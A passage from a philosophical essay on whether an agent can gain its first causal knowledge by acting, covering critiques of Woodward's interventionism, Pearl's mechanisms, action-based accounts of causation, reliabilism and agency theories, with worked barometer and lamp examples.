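Clark Glymour, who helped develop methods for finding causal graphs from data, called the definition "ill-founded, not circular" in 2004. He meant that nobody could use it to identify a direct cause from scratch, though it might still express something fundamental about how causes and interventions relate. Michael Strevens argued in 2007 that anyone who follows the definitions will either reach a dead end or find that the answer depends on whether X causes Y. An enquiry might return to its starting point if,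 for example, an agent wants to check clause I3, that its hand can affect the storms only through the dial. It could clamp the dial and see whether moving its hand still affects the storms. But clamping the dial is also an intervention on the dial with respect to storms, so it would have to meet the same four clauses.

Gijsbers and de Bruin use two analogies to assess these objections. Suppose someone defines the natural numbers by the single rule that if n is a natural number, so is n + 1. We can't use this rule alone to show that 5 is a natural number, because we would first have to show that 4 is, and before that 3, without end. Adding "0 is a natural number" solves the problem. Woodward's definition has a similar form: if I causes X, and certain other conditions hold, then X causes Y. But it has no equivalent of zero, which would be a pair of variables that count as cause and effect without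 appeal to a further intervention.

The other analogy is a country where a law is any rule that the legislature makes law, and the legislature is whichever body the laws authorise to make them. These definitions are also circular, but Gijsbers and de Bruin see nothing absurd in the idea that the first legislature gave itself authority by passing the first law. The definitions might fully capture the concept of law, though they would not explain how anyone could *know* that something was a law. That is a fault in an account of meaning only if the meaning of a word has to include a method for applying it, and Woodward need not accept that it does. Gijsbers and de Bruin conclude that interventionism has a problem of "genesis" and not of analysis: it is unclear how anyone could acquire a first piece of causal knowledge. Michael Baumgartner had already raised this difficulty as a regress of tests.

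The legislature example shows that a circular definition can be consistent, but not that it picks anything out. Suppose two rival assemblies each pass a law declaring that assembly the only legislature. Each satisfies the definitions by its own laws. Which one is actually the legislature depends on which one the courts and the police obey, and the definitions do not mention courts or police.

Strandin proves that Woodward's definition leaves a gap of this kind. The proof considers infinitely many variables with any pattern of correlations. If the correlations allow it, the definition can be satisfied by an endless chain in which each variable causes the next and also serves as an intervention on it. But the definition can always be satisfied by supposing that nothing causes anything, because then no interventions are possible and the definition places no constraints on the correlations. Woodward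 could rule out this causeless world by adding the principle that every correlation has a causal explanation, but he rejects that principle.

Adding a base case that doesn't depend on interventions would create another problem. Suppose Woodward said that a hand causes a dial to move simply because the hand pushes against it. Strandin points out that physical interaction might then explain all the other cases of causation too. Claims about interventions could still be true, but their truth would no longer be what makes something a cause.

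### Pearl's mechanisms

Pearl avoids the regress by treating causal mechanisms as basic and leaving them undefined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his models as lists of equations, one for each variable. Each equation gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and an error term, U, which covers everything the model leaves out. For the barometer, the list would be:

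pressure = U₁

dial = f(pressure, U₂)

storm = g(pressure, U₃)

Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and it must be possible to disrupt one without affecting the others. To intervene on the dial, one replaces its equation with "dial = down" and leaves the rest alone. The model does not have to include whatever moved the dial, so there is no intervention variable whose causes one must trace.

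The difficulty is to know which equations represent mechanisms. Suppose a gardener's records of fertiliser, leaf growth and fruit fit these two equations:

leaf = 2 × fertiliser + U

fruit = fertiliser + 3 × leaf + V

Substituting the equation for leaf into the equation for fruit gives

fruit = 7 × fertiliser + (3U + V)

The gardener could keep the leaf equation and use this new equation for fruit, and the pair would fit the same records perfectly. But the two models imply different effects of intervening. Adding a unit of leaf by intervention adds three units of fruit in the original model but none in the rewritten one, where fruit no longer depends on leaf. The gardener might reject the rewritten model because its error terms, U and 3U + V, are correlated. That would require assuming that the true error terms are independent, which is an assumption about common causes.

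Pearl also requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, apparently including any mechanism that connects X to Y. According to the encyclopedia entry, this risks a more direct circularity than Woodward's account does. If one used Pearl's interventions to explain what it is for X to cause Y, the explanation would refer to the connection it was supposed to explain. Pearl can avoid this by not trying to explain causation, but then his account doesn't help an agent with no knowledge of mechanisms find its first one.

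### Knobs, dials and the hours of a day

Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, start instead from what an agent can do. They imagine a box with a row of dials, each showing a voltage inside the box, and an equal number of knobs. The voltages may influence one another. Suppose knob 1 moves dials 1 and 2, while knob 2 moves only dial 2. Knob 1 may act only on voltage 1, which then drives voltage 2, or it may act on both voltages directly. To tell which, an observer outside the box would already have to know whether voltage 1 drives voltage 2, which is what turning the knob was meant to show.

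Someone could open the box and follow the wires. Janzing and Garrido Mejia doubt that this is a general solution, because tracing a connection from a knob to a voltage is the same kind of task as tracing one between two voltages. Many variables, such as a country's national product, have no wires to follow. An observer could avoid the circle by reporting only what each knob does to each dial, without saying how the voltages affect one another, but would then not understand the box.

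Sometimes the variables themselves stand in the way. Let W, E, S and O be the hours that a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else in a day. Then

W + E + S + O = 24

Nobody can set all four to 7, since that would make a day of 28 hours. A person also cannot add an hour of exercise without taking an hour from something else, so we cannot separate the effect of more exercise on health from the effect of less work, sleep or other activity. If someone works an hour less and exercises an hour more, it is unclear whether they intervened on work or on exercise. Asking what they intended may not settle this, because people do not always understand their own motives.

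Woodward's permissive standard for possible interventions does not help here, because changing one of the four while holding the other three fixed is logically impossible. None of them can therefore be a direct cause of health relative to a set that contains all four. Leaving out O would make an intervention on exercise possible, but "an hour more exercise" would then mean an hour less of everything else.

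### Choosing the elementary actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose to choose a set of elementary actions first and let these define the causal direction. X causes Y, relative to the set, if every action in it is one of two kinds:

- it changes X but preserves the relation between X and Y, or
- it preserves X but changes that relation.

In one example, a child places a ball on a sloping track, and sensors further along measure its speed. An older child may start the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not the speed measured for each position. Moving the sensors changes that speed and leaves the starting positions as they were. So position causes speed. Changing the speeds while preserving how positions depend on speeds would take two carefully matched actions.

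The direction of causation can depend on circumstances. Suppose ten rabbits have plenty of food and eat 100 grams each. Adding two rabbits raises the total eaten from 1,000 to 1,200 grams but doesn't change the amount per rabbit. Giving the ten rabbits an appetiser raises both, and the total stays at ten times the amount per rabbit. The amount per rabbit therefore causes the total. Now suppose the ten rabbits have only 600 grams to share. Adding two rabbits cuts the amount per rabbit from 60 grams to 50 but doesn't change the total, while putting out more food raises both. In this case the total causes the amount per rabbit, although the arithmetic connecting them is the same.

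The causal direction can also depend only on the choice of actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe a bank customer who can transfer money between a savings account and a current account, and pay money into or out of the current account. Transfers change the savings balance but preserve the rule that the two balances add up to a certain sum. Payments change that sum but leave the savings balance alone. By the definition, the savings balance therefore causes the current balance. If the bank instead took payments only through the savings account, the current balance would cause the savings balance, and the same transfers would count as interventions on the current account.

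Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this dependence may be worrying, but they see no way to avoid it when the "hardware" does not show what an action acts on. They also show that the resulting arrows have statistical consequences. If independent random devices control the different kinds of action, the variables satisfy the Markov condition, as they would with an ordinary causal graph. This still holds when other variables in the world take over some of the control.

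### Does causal judgement come back in?

The definition does not use the word "intervention", but it assumes that the actions come from outside the system and that the system's state does not influence them. This condition, called exogeneity, is causal. If an agent moved the barometer's dial in response to a pressure gauge, it would have to know that the pressure had influenced its pushes before it could exclude those pushes.

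Choosing which actions to call elementary raises another problem. Consider the poor sleeper whose tablets work only because the sleeper believes in them. Suppose the elementary actions are swallowing a tablet of the drug and moving to a quieter room. Swallowing the tablet changes the amount of drug in the body, and sleep changes with it by a fixed rule, from 6 hours without the drug to 6.5 with it. Moving to the quieter room changes the rule but not the amount of drug. Relative to these two actions, therefore, the drug causes sleep.

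That verdict fails if someone can also hide the drug in the sleeper's food. This would change the amount of drug without the extra half-hour, so it would change both the drug and the rule and fit neither kind. But people would think of this action only if they already suspected that the drug and the belief might have separate effects. We can't identify the right actions by their simplicity, since swallowing a tablet is at least as simple as hiding a drug in food.

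Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that their framework does not explain why some actions are more elementary than others, though they suggest that physics might one day provide a measure of an action's complexity. Such a measure might involve no causal judgement, but then there would be no guarantee that it separated the drug from the belief. If people chose actions in order to separate the two, they would be using causal knowledge.

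This matters less to an agent that only wants to know what its own actions will achieve. The relative verdict is a reliable guide for such an agent as long as the available actions stay the same. It becomes misleading when a new action is available, such as taking the drug in a form the sleeper does not notice.

### Actions as transformations of a state

Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, gives a more detailed account of what an action is. He wants a robot to be able to learn causal models by acting, and objects that existing theories do not specify which physical changes count as interventions. In his account, an action *a* is a function, do(*a*), that turns each possible state of the world into another state. After the agent has acted, a process runs without further interference and produces an outcome:

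outcome of *a* = process(do(*a*)(state))

His example is a robot arm with a set of dominoes. Its actions include placing a domino, removing one, putting up a barrier and choosing which domino to push. The process is pushing the chosen domino and waiting for everything to stop falling. The robot's model may record only whether each domino is standing or lying down. Such a model is accurate if recording the scene and then removing a domino in the model gives the same result as removing the real domino and then recording the scene.

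Cohen defines a mechanism as a rule that predicts one part of the outcome from other parts and keeps working after many further actions. Suppose domino 6 stands right behind domino 5, so that if 5 falls, 6 falls. This rule still holds if the robot removes domino 2 or domino 9, but not if it puts a barrier between 5 and 6. A rule that predicts domino 6 from domino 2 fails after more actions, such as removing domino 4. An action is a "surgical" intervention if it breaks exactly one mechanism and puts a new one in its place.

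A simplified barometer shows how this can reveal a causal direction. Suppose low pressure always brings both a fallen dial and a storm. We push the dial down on a high-pressure day, and no storm comes. If pressure fixes both the dial and the storm, the push breaks only the rule for the dial. If instead pressure fixes the dial and the dial fixes the storm, the push breaks both rules. So the push is surgical, in the sense of breaking only one rule, only on the first picture, which is the correct one. An agent that could move the dial only by changing the air pressure would break neither rule on either picture, so the answer again depends on which actions are available.

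Cohen's account still rests on causal facts. Each do(*a*) gives a result for every possible starting state, including states in which the agent never takes the action, and Cohen notes that this builds in claims about what would have happened if the agent had. The account therefore starts with means-end links, which are facts about what the agent's actions do, and derives from them which variables affect which.

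It also describes the world more fully than an agent usually can. The state includes the air pressure whether or not the agent can perceive it, so the function for pushing the dial leaves the pressure unchanged, whatever led the agent to push. Cohen sets aside the problems of an agent that sees only part of the state and so may not be able to tell, for example, whether its pushes have varied with the pressure.

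## Can an agent establish that its own action was an intervention?

In the nineteenth century, Louis Pasteur and Félix Pouchet disagreed about whether life could arise from lifeless matter. Experimenters tried to remove every living thing from air by heating it, filtering it through cotton or passing it through sulphuric acid, and then checked whether life still appeared. If nothing grew, Pasteur could say that the treatment had removed the germs and changed nothing else that mattered. Believers in spontaneous generation could reply that it had also destroyed a lifeless ingredient of the air from which life arises. The two sides could therefore agree about what grew and still draw opposite conclusions. Baumgartner and Drouet, in *Identifying intervention variables*, treat this as a dispute about whether the experimenters' actions were interventions.

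Baumgartner and Drouet also give a more ordinary example. A researcher who wants to know whether depression causes insomnia gives patients an antidepressant and checks whether they sleep better. The result is informative only if the drug doesn't directly make people sleepy, so someone has to study its side effects first. But that study is also an experiment, and interpreting it requires causal knowledge too.

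### The regress of identification

Baumgartner, in *Interdefining Causation and Intervention*, argues that on Woodward's definitions each study requires an earlier one, without end. Suppose an agent moves a barometer's dial by hand and wants to verify that this is an intervention on the dial with respect to storms. Let I₁ be the hand, X the dial and Y the storms. The agent must show, among other things, that the hand causes the dial to move. If it uses only Woodward's definition of a cause, it must reason as follows.

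1. I₁ causes X only if some possible intervention on I₁ would change X. Call the variable that would carry out this intervention I₂.
2. I₂ can do this only if it causes I₁, so some possible intervention on I₂, by a variable I₃, must change I₁.
3. I₃ must in turn cause I₂, which requires an I₄, and so on.

The agent must also show that the hand affects the storms, if at all, only through the dial. Clamping the dial to test this, as in the earlier example, starts another series of checks, because the agent would have to show that the clamping was itself an intervention.

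Woodward's other two conditions also mention causes, so they lead to similar series. Baumgartner calls these series identification regresses and concludes that nobody using only these definitions could identify even one intervention in a finite number of steps.

The hand can still be an intervention. If all the required interventions are possible, it meets the definition whether or not anyone checks. An agent can also sometimes know a claim without first verifying everything the claim requires. Someone who knows that a sack weighs more than 10 kilograms can infer that it weighs more than 9 without weighing it again. Similarly, an agent that already knew its hand moved the dial could infer that some possible intervention on the hand would change the dial. The regress is therefore a problem only if the agent has no other way to learn that its hand moves the dial.

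### Prior knowledge and the coin toss

Woodward replies that people do have such knowledge. Suppose researchers toss a coin to decide which patients get a drug. The toss doesn't cure anyone by itself, and it is independent of the other causes of recovery. Everyone accepts that it is an intervention on treatment with respect to recovery, so researchers can apparently start from there without a regress.

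Baumgartner agrees that people are as certain of this as they can be of any empirical matter, but he asks what justifies their certainty. If the justification comes from Woodward's definitions, researchers have to know that the coin causes the treatment, and therefore that some possible intervention on the coin would change who gets treated. To know that, they must know that something could cause the coin to land differently in the right way, and so on. He calls this a justification regress. Appealing to prior knowledge only moves the problem from identifying the intervention to justifying the belief that it is one.

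People often recognise things without applying a definition, though. Most buyers judge whether a ring is gold by its price, an engraving or the shop's reputation, rather than by chemical analysis. Perhaps researchers recognise interventions by a similar rule of thumb, such as "a coin toss is an intervention on whatever it decides".

Baumgartner replies that a rule of thumb needs validation. People can confirm that price is a good sign of gold by analysing some rings and finding that the expensive ones usually are gold. If nobody could analyse a ring, even in principle, this check would be impossible. He thinks the rule about coins cannot be checked either, because nobody can complete the test for interventions that Woodward's definitions require in even one case.

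A defender of Woodward might answer that testing for gold leads to a regress too. Nitric acid dissolves or discolours many cheaper metals but not gold, and this is a causal fact. Someone might want to explain that fact by probabilities, and the probabilities by frequencies. Baumgartner replies that each of these explanations uses concepts that are independent of the ones before, and people can stop at whichever level they take as basic. A chemist, for example, will usually stop at the chemical analysis. Woodward defines "cause" by "intervention" and "intervention" by "cause", and takes neither as basic, so there is no level at which to stop.

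Baumgartner concludes that people who are sure about the coin must understand causation in some other way. One possibility is the philosopher Patrick Suppes's 1970 theory, which roughly counts an earlier event as a cause of a later one if it makes the later one more likely and no third factor screens off the correlation. Researchers could check in a finite number of steps that heads comes before treatment, makes it more likely, and has no further correlation with recovery once they hold treatment fixed. They would also have to check that the coin was not correlated with any other cause of recovery. Baumgartner acknowledges that Suppes's theory has faults, since some causes make their effects less likely, and claims only that a theory of this kind gives researchers a test they can finish.

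The argument about rules of thumb is less convincing than it first seems. Gijsbers and de Bruin accept that people can validate one test as a sign of another only by comparing the two. But they point out that people might have started with a cruder notion of causation, learned a good deal by using it, and later adopted Woodward's because it organised and extended what they had learned. In that case, the earlier judgements would be the test of the later notion, which would have to fit most of them. The history of gold supports this reply. People could tell gold from brass long before anyone could define gold chemically, and a chemical definition that excluded most of what they called gold would not have been a definition of gold.

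Baumgartner is still right that the first causal judgements must rest on something other than Woodward's definitions. Gijsbers and de Bruin think these judgements rest on the experience of acting.

### Assuming an intervention

An agent that can't justify believing that a variable is an intervention could assume that it is and see what follows. Baumgartner illustrates this with four variables, I, X, Y and Z, where X screens off every correlation among the other three. To put numbers on his example, suppose the variables are four lamps, each on half of the time. Lamps I, Y and Z each match lamp X 90% of the time, independently of one another, so any two of them match each other 82% of the time.

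Four causal graphs fit these records, given the Markov and faithfulness conditions. The last two columns show how often Y would be on if the agent switched on X or I by intervention.

| Graph | Arrows | Y on after switching on X | Y on after switching on I |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | I → X, X → Y, X → Z | 90% | 82% |
| (b) | X → I, X → Y, X → Z | 90% | 50% |
| (c) | Y → X, X → I, X → Z | 50% | 50% |
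| (d) | Z → X, X → I, X → Y | 90% | 50% |

Suppose the agent assumes that I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y. This implies that I causes X, which is true only in graph (a), so an assumption about a single lamp settles the direction of all three arrows. The agent also learns that it can turn on Y using either X or I.

The reasoning is valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises are. But the agent could have assumed instead that Y is an intervention variable for X with respect to I, and reached graph (c) by equally valid reasoning. If it had assumed that Z is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y, it would have reached graph (d). At most one of the three assumptions is true, because no graph in the table has more than one arrow into X. If graph (b) is correct, all three are false. More records of the same kind would not help the agent choose between the four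 graphs, because all four predict the same records.

The choice of graph matters to an agent that wants lamp Y on. If it assumes graph (a) but graph (c) is true, it will expect Y to be on 90% of the time after it switches on X, but Y will still be on only half of the time. The agent could learn from this mismatch that its assumption was wrong, but only if switching on X was an intervention. If the agent tended to switch on X when Y was already on, graph (c) could still look like graph (a).

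Some theories state assumptions and work out their consequences, and Clark Glymour compares them to Euclid's geometry. Baumgartner accepts this project as legitimate and says it yields a logic of causal reasoning. An agent can use that logic to work out what would follow if the variable I were an intervention variable, but an agent that wants light needs to know which graph is true.

### No causes in, no causes out

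The lamps illustrate Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out". She explains it in *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (2011) by setting out the three-premise argument behind a randomised controlled trial (RCT).

1. If two things are probabilistically dependent, there is a causal explanation for it.
2. Everything else that is causally relevant to the outcome, apart from the treatment and its effects, has the same distribution in both groups.
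3. The outcome is more probable in the treated group.

If all three premises are true, the treatment must have caused the outcome in some members of the group. Only the third premise is about how often things happen. The second, which rules out confounders, is itself a causal claim.

The slogan is consistent with an agent learning about one cause without knowing all the others. *Remarks on Chapter 3 of Cartwright's Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*, a set of course notes on her 1989 book, gives her formula, on which a cause must make its effect more probable in populations alike in every other causally relevant respect. The notes quote Cartwright as saying that some methods avoid the need for full information, but that their justification still depends on this formula. Randomisation is such a method, since it works only if the coin is independent of the other causes.

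Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, reads the slogan as being about vocabulary as well as evidence. Causal conclusions need substantive assumptions that can't be stated in the vocabulary of statistics alone. For example, a statistician can use probabilities alone to say that a coin flip is uncorrelated with patients' ages, but not that it is uncorrelated with every other *cause* of recovery.

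Cartwright calls trials "self-validating" because their design includes reasons to accept their second and third premises. Random assignment, blinding and careful supervision support the second, and a large sample supports the third. She says explicitly that this support is not a guarantee. In *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, Deaton and Cartwright (2017) likewise deny that randomisation makes the two groups equal in everything but the treatment.

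Doubts about the premises limit how much support a trial can give its conclusion. If an argument has ten independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Cartwright, in *Are RCTs the gold standard?*, says that a conclusion can be no more probable than its weakest premise. This is slightly too strong, since a drug may work even if its trial was bad, and researchers may have other evidence that it does.

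If the slogan means that an agent can draw causal conclusions only from causal premises it already knows, then the agent could never infer its first piece of causal knowledge. So an agent with any causal knowledge must either have some that it did not infer, or be able to learn from premises that are true but that it does not know.

### Being exogenous and being known to be exogenous

An action is exogenous if its causes are independent of the other causes of the result. An agent *treats* an action as exogenous if it attributes to the action the difference between what happens when it acts and what happens when it doesn't. An agent *knows* that an action is exogenous if it has good enough grounds for believing so. Baumgartner's regresses arise when an agent tries to acquire this knowledge, but the agent may be able to learn what its actions cause without it.

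Two agents each push a barometer's dial down on some days and hold it up on others. As in the earlier barometer example, pressure is low on 30% of days, and storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. One agent decides by tossing a coin each morning. The other believes it chooses at random, but its joints ache slightly when pressure falls, and this unnoticed ache leads it to push the dial down on 80% of low-pressure days and 20% of high-pressure days. Both agents treat their actions as exogenous, and neither has checked whether they are.

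| | Storms after pushing down | Storms after holding up |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that tosses a coin | 31% | 31% |
| Agent with aching joints | 54% | 17% |

The coin-tossing agent correctly concludes that pushing the dial doesn't bring storms, while the aching agent wrongly concludes that it does. Both knew the same things about their actions, but only the coin-tossing agent's actions were exogenous. An agent that tossed a coin but refused to draw conclusions from the results would also have exogenous actions, but it would learn nothing about what its pushes do.

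So to learn in this way what its actions cause, an agent needs its actions to be exogenous and needs to treat them as exogenous, but it does not need to know that they are. An epsilon-greedy learner, for example, is a simple program that tallies results and has no concept of exogeneity. The causal assumption that Cartwright's slogan requires is built into the learner's rule, which takes it directly from "this action has had better results" to "take this action". The rule does not check the assumption, but the learner can succeed when the assumption is true.

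This reply covers only the effects of the agent's own action. To attribute an effect to the dial itself, or to the drug in a tablet, the agent also needs the no-side-route condition to be true. That condition was false for the poor sleeper with the coin.

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge and justification, supports the view that the coin-tossing agent knows its pushes don't bring storms, and hasn't only been lucky. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, a simple version holds that a belief is justified if and only if it has a sufficiently reliable source. The believer need not also be justified in thinking that the source is reliable. A source is reliable if it usually leads to true beliefs. "Results of my coin tosses" may be a very reliable source, but the reliability of "results of whatever I choose to do" depends on how many of the agent's choices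 are like the aching agent's.

### Can a source certify itself?

Many philosophers think that reliabilism makes knowledge too easy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, a driver whose petrol gauge is reliable, though she doesn't know this. On many occasions she looks at the gauge and believes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. She notes that the gauge was right every time and concludes that it is reliable. Every step uses a reliable process, so reliabilism seems to allow that she now knows her gauge is reliable, although she has never looked inside the tank.

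An agent could try to certify its own experiments in the same way. Suppose the aching agent repeats its experiment ten times and finds each time that storms are far more common after it pushes the dial. Each time, it writes in its notebook, "My experiment indicated that the dial brings storms, and the dial does bring storms." After ten entries, it concludes that its experiments are always right and that its actions must therefore be exogenous. The coin-tossing agent could compile the same perfect record while reaching the opposite conclusion about the dial. An agent would get this record whether or not its actions were exogenous, so the record is no evidence that they are.

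*Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) asks why people shouldn't be able to use a legitimate method to certify its own legitimacy. The notebooks suggest that this is because an illegitimate method would also have passed its own test. William Alston, who named this kind of reasoning "epistemic circularity", made the same point about crystal balls. If crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its users can establish this from its record, as judged by more gazing. But this does not help people who want to know which sources to trust, because it does not distinguish a reliable source from an unreliable one.

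The epistemologist Stewart Cohen states a principle meant to stop such reasoning: a source can give someone knowledge only if they know that it is reliable. For the principle to work, they would have to know this *first*, without relying on the source. An agent could then learn from its actions only after establishing that they were exogenous. But it would need another source to establish that, and would first have to know that this other source was reliable, and so on. This is the ancient "problem of the criterion", and it has the same form as Baumgartner's regress. The strict principle would rule out knowledge from sight and memory as well as from an agent's own experiments, since nobody can check sight or memory without at some point relying on them.

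It is therefore more plausible to reject the strict principle and accept that an agent can learn what its actions do before it knows that they are exogenous. The notebook argument still fails, because the agent would be using its experiments to show that its actions in those same experiments were exogenous. The encyclopedia finds no fully satisfactory account of how someone can consistently allow the agent to learn what its actions do in this way but not to learn from the results that they were exogenous.

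An agent may learn quite well from its choices while it has no reason to suspect them, but it needs more once it has such a reason. If people have reason to think that a source is unreliable, this undermines the beliefs they base on it, and they can't restore those beliefs by consulting the same source again. Likewise, an agent that discovers that aching joints have sometimes influenced what it does needs independent grounds for trusting its other results.

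Roxanne could get independent grounds by putting a dipstick in the tank. The aching agent could start choosing by coin toss, and would see the gap between 54% and 17% disappear. The disagreement between the two methods would show that at least one was misleading, but the agent would have to rely on what it knew about coins and joints to decide that the coin was better. An agent would learn less from agreement if both methods could share a fault. A poor sleeper who replaced the coin with a die would find the same extra half-hour of sleep, because the sleeper would still know which nights included a tablet.

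## Does the experience of acting give a starting point free of causal assumptions?

If an agent needs causal knowledge to recognise an intervention, it must get its first causal knowledge some other way. Several philosophers think this knowledge comes from the experience of acting. On this view, someone who kicks a tree and brings down an apple can learn that kicking brings down apples without first having a theory of causation, or even the concept of a cause. David Hume considered a related idea in the eighteenth century and rejected it.

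### Hume on willing

Hume held that people's ideas are copies of earlier "impressions", meaning sensations and feelings, so any idea of causal power must come from some impression. He could not find that impression by watching one billiard ball strike another, because all anyone sees is one ball moving and then the other. In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he asks whether willing an action supplies it, since people seem to feel their own power when they decide to raise an arm and it rises.

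Hume argues that the experience of acting does not reveal a power by which the will moves the body. People know only from experience that they can move their fingers at will but not their liver. If they felt a power in one case and its absence in the other, they would understand why the will's influence stops where it does. Someone whose arm has just become paralysed will try to move it, and feels as much in command of it as a healthy person does. Hume also points out that the will moves an arm through nerves and muscles, yet people who have never heard of nerves move their arms without difficulty, so whatever they feel cannot be the power that moves the arm. He concludes that people learn that the will moves the arm just as they learn that one ball moves another, by finding that the second event regularly follows the first.

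These arguments count against the idea that a single act of will reveals a causal connection, but they don't show that someone who acts many times learns no more than someone who watches. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people can observe causation, but as Strandin notes, she conceded to Hume that they don't sense it the way they sense redness. Strandin suggests depth perception as a better comparison. People judge distance from many cues, including the difference between the two eyes' views and the way a scene shifts as they move. None of these cues is an impression of distance, but together they are a good guide to it.

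### Von Wright's definition

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright defined causes by what people can do. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), he says that p is a cause of q if and only if we could bring about q by doing p, or could remove or prevent q by suppressing p.

"Bring about" sounds like another way of saying "cause", which would make the definition circular. Von Wright answers by distinguishing an action's result from its consequences. If I open a window, the result is that the window opens. This is part of what it means to have opened it, so in his view my action does not cause the window to open. The open window may then cause the room to cool, which is a consequence. Strandin agrees with the point about meaning but points out that the same holds for a storm. If a storm broke the window, it follows that the window broke, yet nobody doubts that "the storm broke the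 window" describes causation.

Von Wright also thought that acting introduces people to the idea of what would otherwise have happened. To believe that I can open the window, I must believe that it will open if I act and stay shut if I don't. A record of what happened does not contain both possibilities. Testing a causal claim therefore takes at least two observations, one of the system left alone and one of it after somebody has interfered.

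Von Wright thought that interference rules out a common cause because actions have no causes. If a barometer falls by itself, air pressure may cause both the fall and the rain that follows. If a person makes it fall, von Wright says, the fall has no cause, so it cannot share one with the rain. But he also accepted that the bodily movement involved in an action can have ordinary physical causes, and Strandin objects that one of these might also affect the rain. In the earlier example of Cheryl, a potassium deficiency influenced her reaching for a banana, even if we describe the reaching as an action.

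### Menzies and Price's agent probabilities

Peter Menzies and Huw Price gave a probabilistic version of the theory in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). In their account, A is a cause of B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. It is an effective way if

P_A(B) > P_¬A(B)

where P_A(B) is the "agent probability" of B given A. This is the probability that B would have if the agent chose to bring about A as a free act, so that A's history began with that choice.

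Strandin uses an example to show how agent probabilities differ from ordinary ones. People who walk into a doctor's office are, on average, less healthy than people who don't, so seeing someone go in is evidence that they are ill. But someone who decides to stay at home does not gain a reason to think they are well. For the person deciding, the visit does not change the probability of already being ill, so the correlation does not show that the visit is a means to illness or health. Similarly, a person who imagines freely pushing down a barometer's dial should not expect more storms as a result.

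An agent probability resembles Pearl's P(B | do(A)), since A has a new history in both. But Menzies and Price hoped to explain causation, which Pearl leaves undefined, so they needed an account of acting that does not use the concept of a cause.

Menzies and Price think people learn what "bringing about" means from their own experience of doing one thing and thereby achieving another. In this experience, the earlier event is the person's own action, and the person wants the later event and believes that the action makes it more likely. Menzies and Price compare this to the way a child can learn what "looks red" means without a definition, from someone who points to red things.

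Woodward objected that people acquire causal concepts largely through practical skills, which they need not derive from conscious experiences. Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, replies that he and Menzies meant "experience" in the sense in which a school asks for teachers with experience, which requires having taught and not just having watched lessons.

Price has also dropped the claim that people must first grasp the concept of agency. Our ancestors had to be agents, he says, but they did not have to think of themselves as agents. An anthropologist can use causal language to describe how our ancestors came to talk about causes, even if they had no such language at the start. This account would not satisfy someone who wanted to know what a world must contain for causation to exist. Price admits that "agency" would be a poor answer to that question, like saying that bricks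 are made from a special kind of brick.

His account could explain how people acquired a concept of cause, but an agent also needs to know which of its apparent successes are real. Suppose villagers want rain and believe that dancing makes it more likely. They dance, and it rains. They have had the experience that Menzies and Price describe, whether or not the dance caused the rain. According to Strandin, Menzies and Price accept that the frequencies an agent observes may differ by chance from the true ones. Such errors tend to shrink with more trials. But if the villagers feel like dancing when clouds gather, more trials will make them more confident that dancing brings rain, even if it doesn't.

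### Causes nobody can manipulate

Friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but nobody can bring about an earthquake by moving the plates. Agency theories have to explain what it means to say that the friction caused the earthquake.

Von Wright's solution was to break large events into smaller ones. No one could have made Vesuvius erupt and destroy Pompeii. But the destruction consisted of events such as stones falling on people and killing them, and roofs collapsing under a load, and people can drop stones and load roofs.

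Menzies and Price considered imagining an ideal agent strong enough to move the tectonic plates. They rejected this because the corresponding idea for colour runs into a difficulty. Some pigments change colour when light falls on them, so even an ideal observer could not see the colour they had in the dark. Menzies and Price appealed to resemblance instead. They held that when an agent can bring about B by bringing about A, this is because of certain intrinsic features of the situation, which they take to be non-causal. If another pair of events has closely similar features, those events are also cause and effect, even if nobody can manipulate them. In the earthquake case, they rely on the resemblance to artificial simulations in which seismologists reproduce the movement of plates.

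In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward objects that a small model can look like the real thing and still leave out causes that matter only at full size. A model can also include causes that matter only at small scale. Surface tension largely governs ripples a few millimetres long but has almost no effect on ocean waves, so a tabletop sea may look right and behave differently. We can tell whether a model resembles the earthquake in the right ways only if we know whether the same causes are at work in both. The resemblance is then causal, so Menzies and Price have not reduced causation to anything else.

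Strandin reports a further objection that Daniel Hausman and Woodward have both made. If certain intrinsic features make friction a cause of earthquakes whether or not anyone can act on the plates, it is hard to see what agency contributes to the causal relation. Agency may only explain how people came to notice such relations. Price replies that Woodward must also extend his conclusions from cases people can test to cases they can't. Strandin thinks the two situations differ, because Woodward needs a principle for this extension as a guide to which causal claims are true, while Menzies and Price use such a principle to say what makes those claims true.

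An agent looking for its first causal knowledge can start with things it can act on, such as trees and apples, and ignore earthquakes. The objection about earthquakes still matters later, when the agent wants to apply what it has learned from its own actions to events that are not actions.

### The dial and the sky

Woodward's counterexample to Menzies and Price is the earlier case in which an experimenter checks the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial is again correlated with storms, although it does not cause them.

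The experimenter could make this mistake without an instrument, just by glancing at the sky. Suppose the sky is dark on 70% of low-pressure mornings and 10% of the others, and the experimenter pushes the dial down whenever it is dark. With the probabilities from the original barometer example, storms follow about 63% of the pushes and 19% of the other mornings.

The experimenter's choice is free, whether that means uncoerced or undetermined, but it is not exogenous. Menzies and Price could add that the action must not be correlated with the other causes of the result. Woodward finds this requirement suggested in Price's earlier work, but points out that it has nothing to do with the ordinary meaning of a free action. The placebo effect shows that they would also have to require the action to affect the result only through the supposed cause. Together, these two requirements are close to Woodward's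 definition of an intervention, and they use the concept of a cause.

### From doing to intervening

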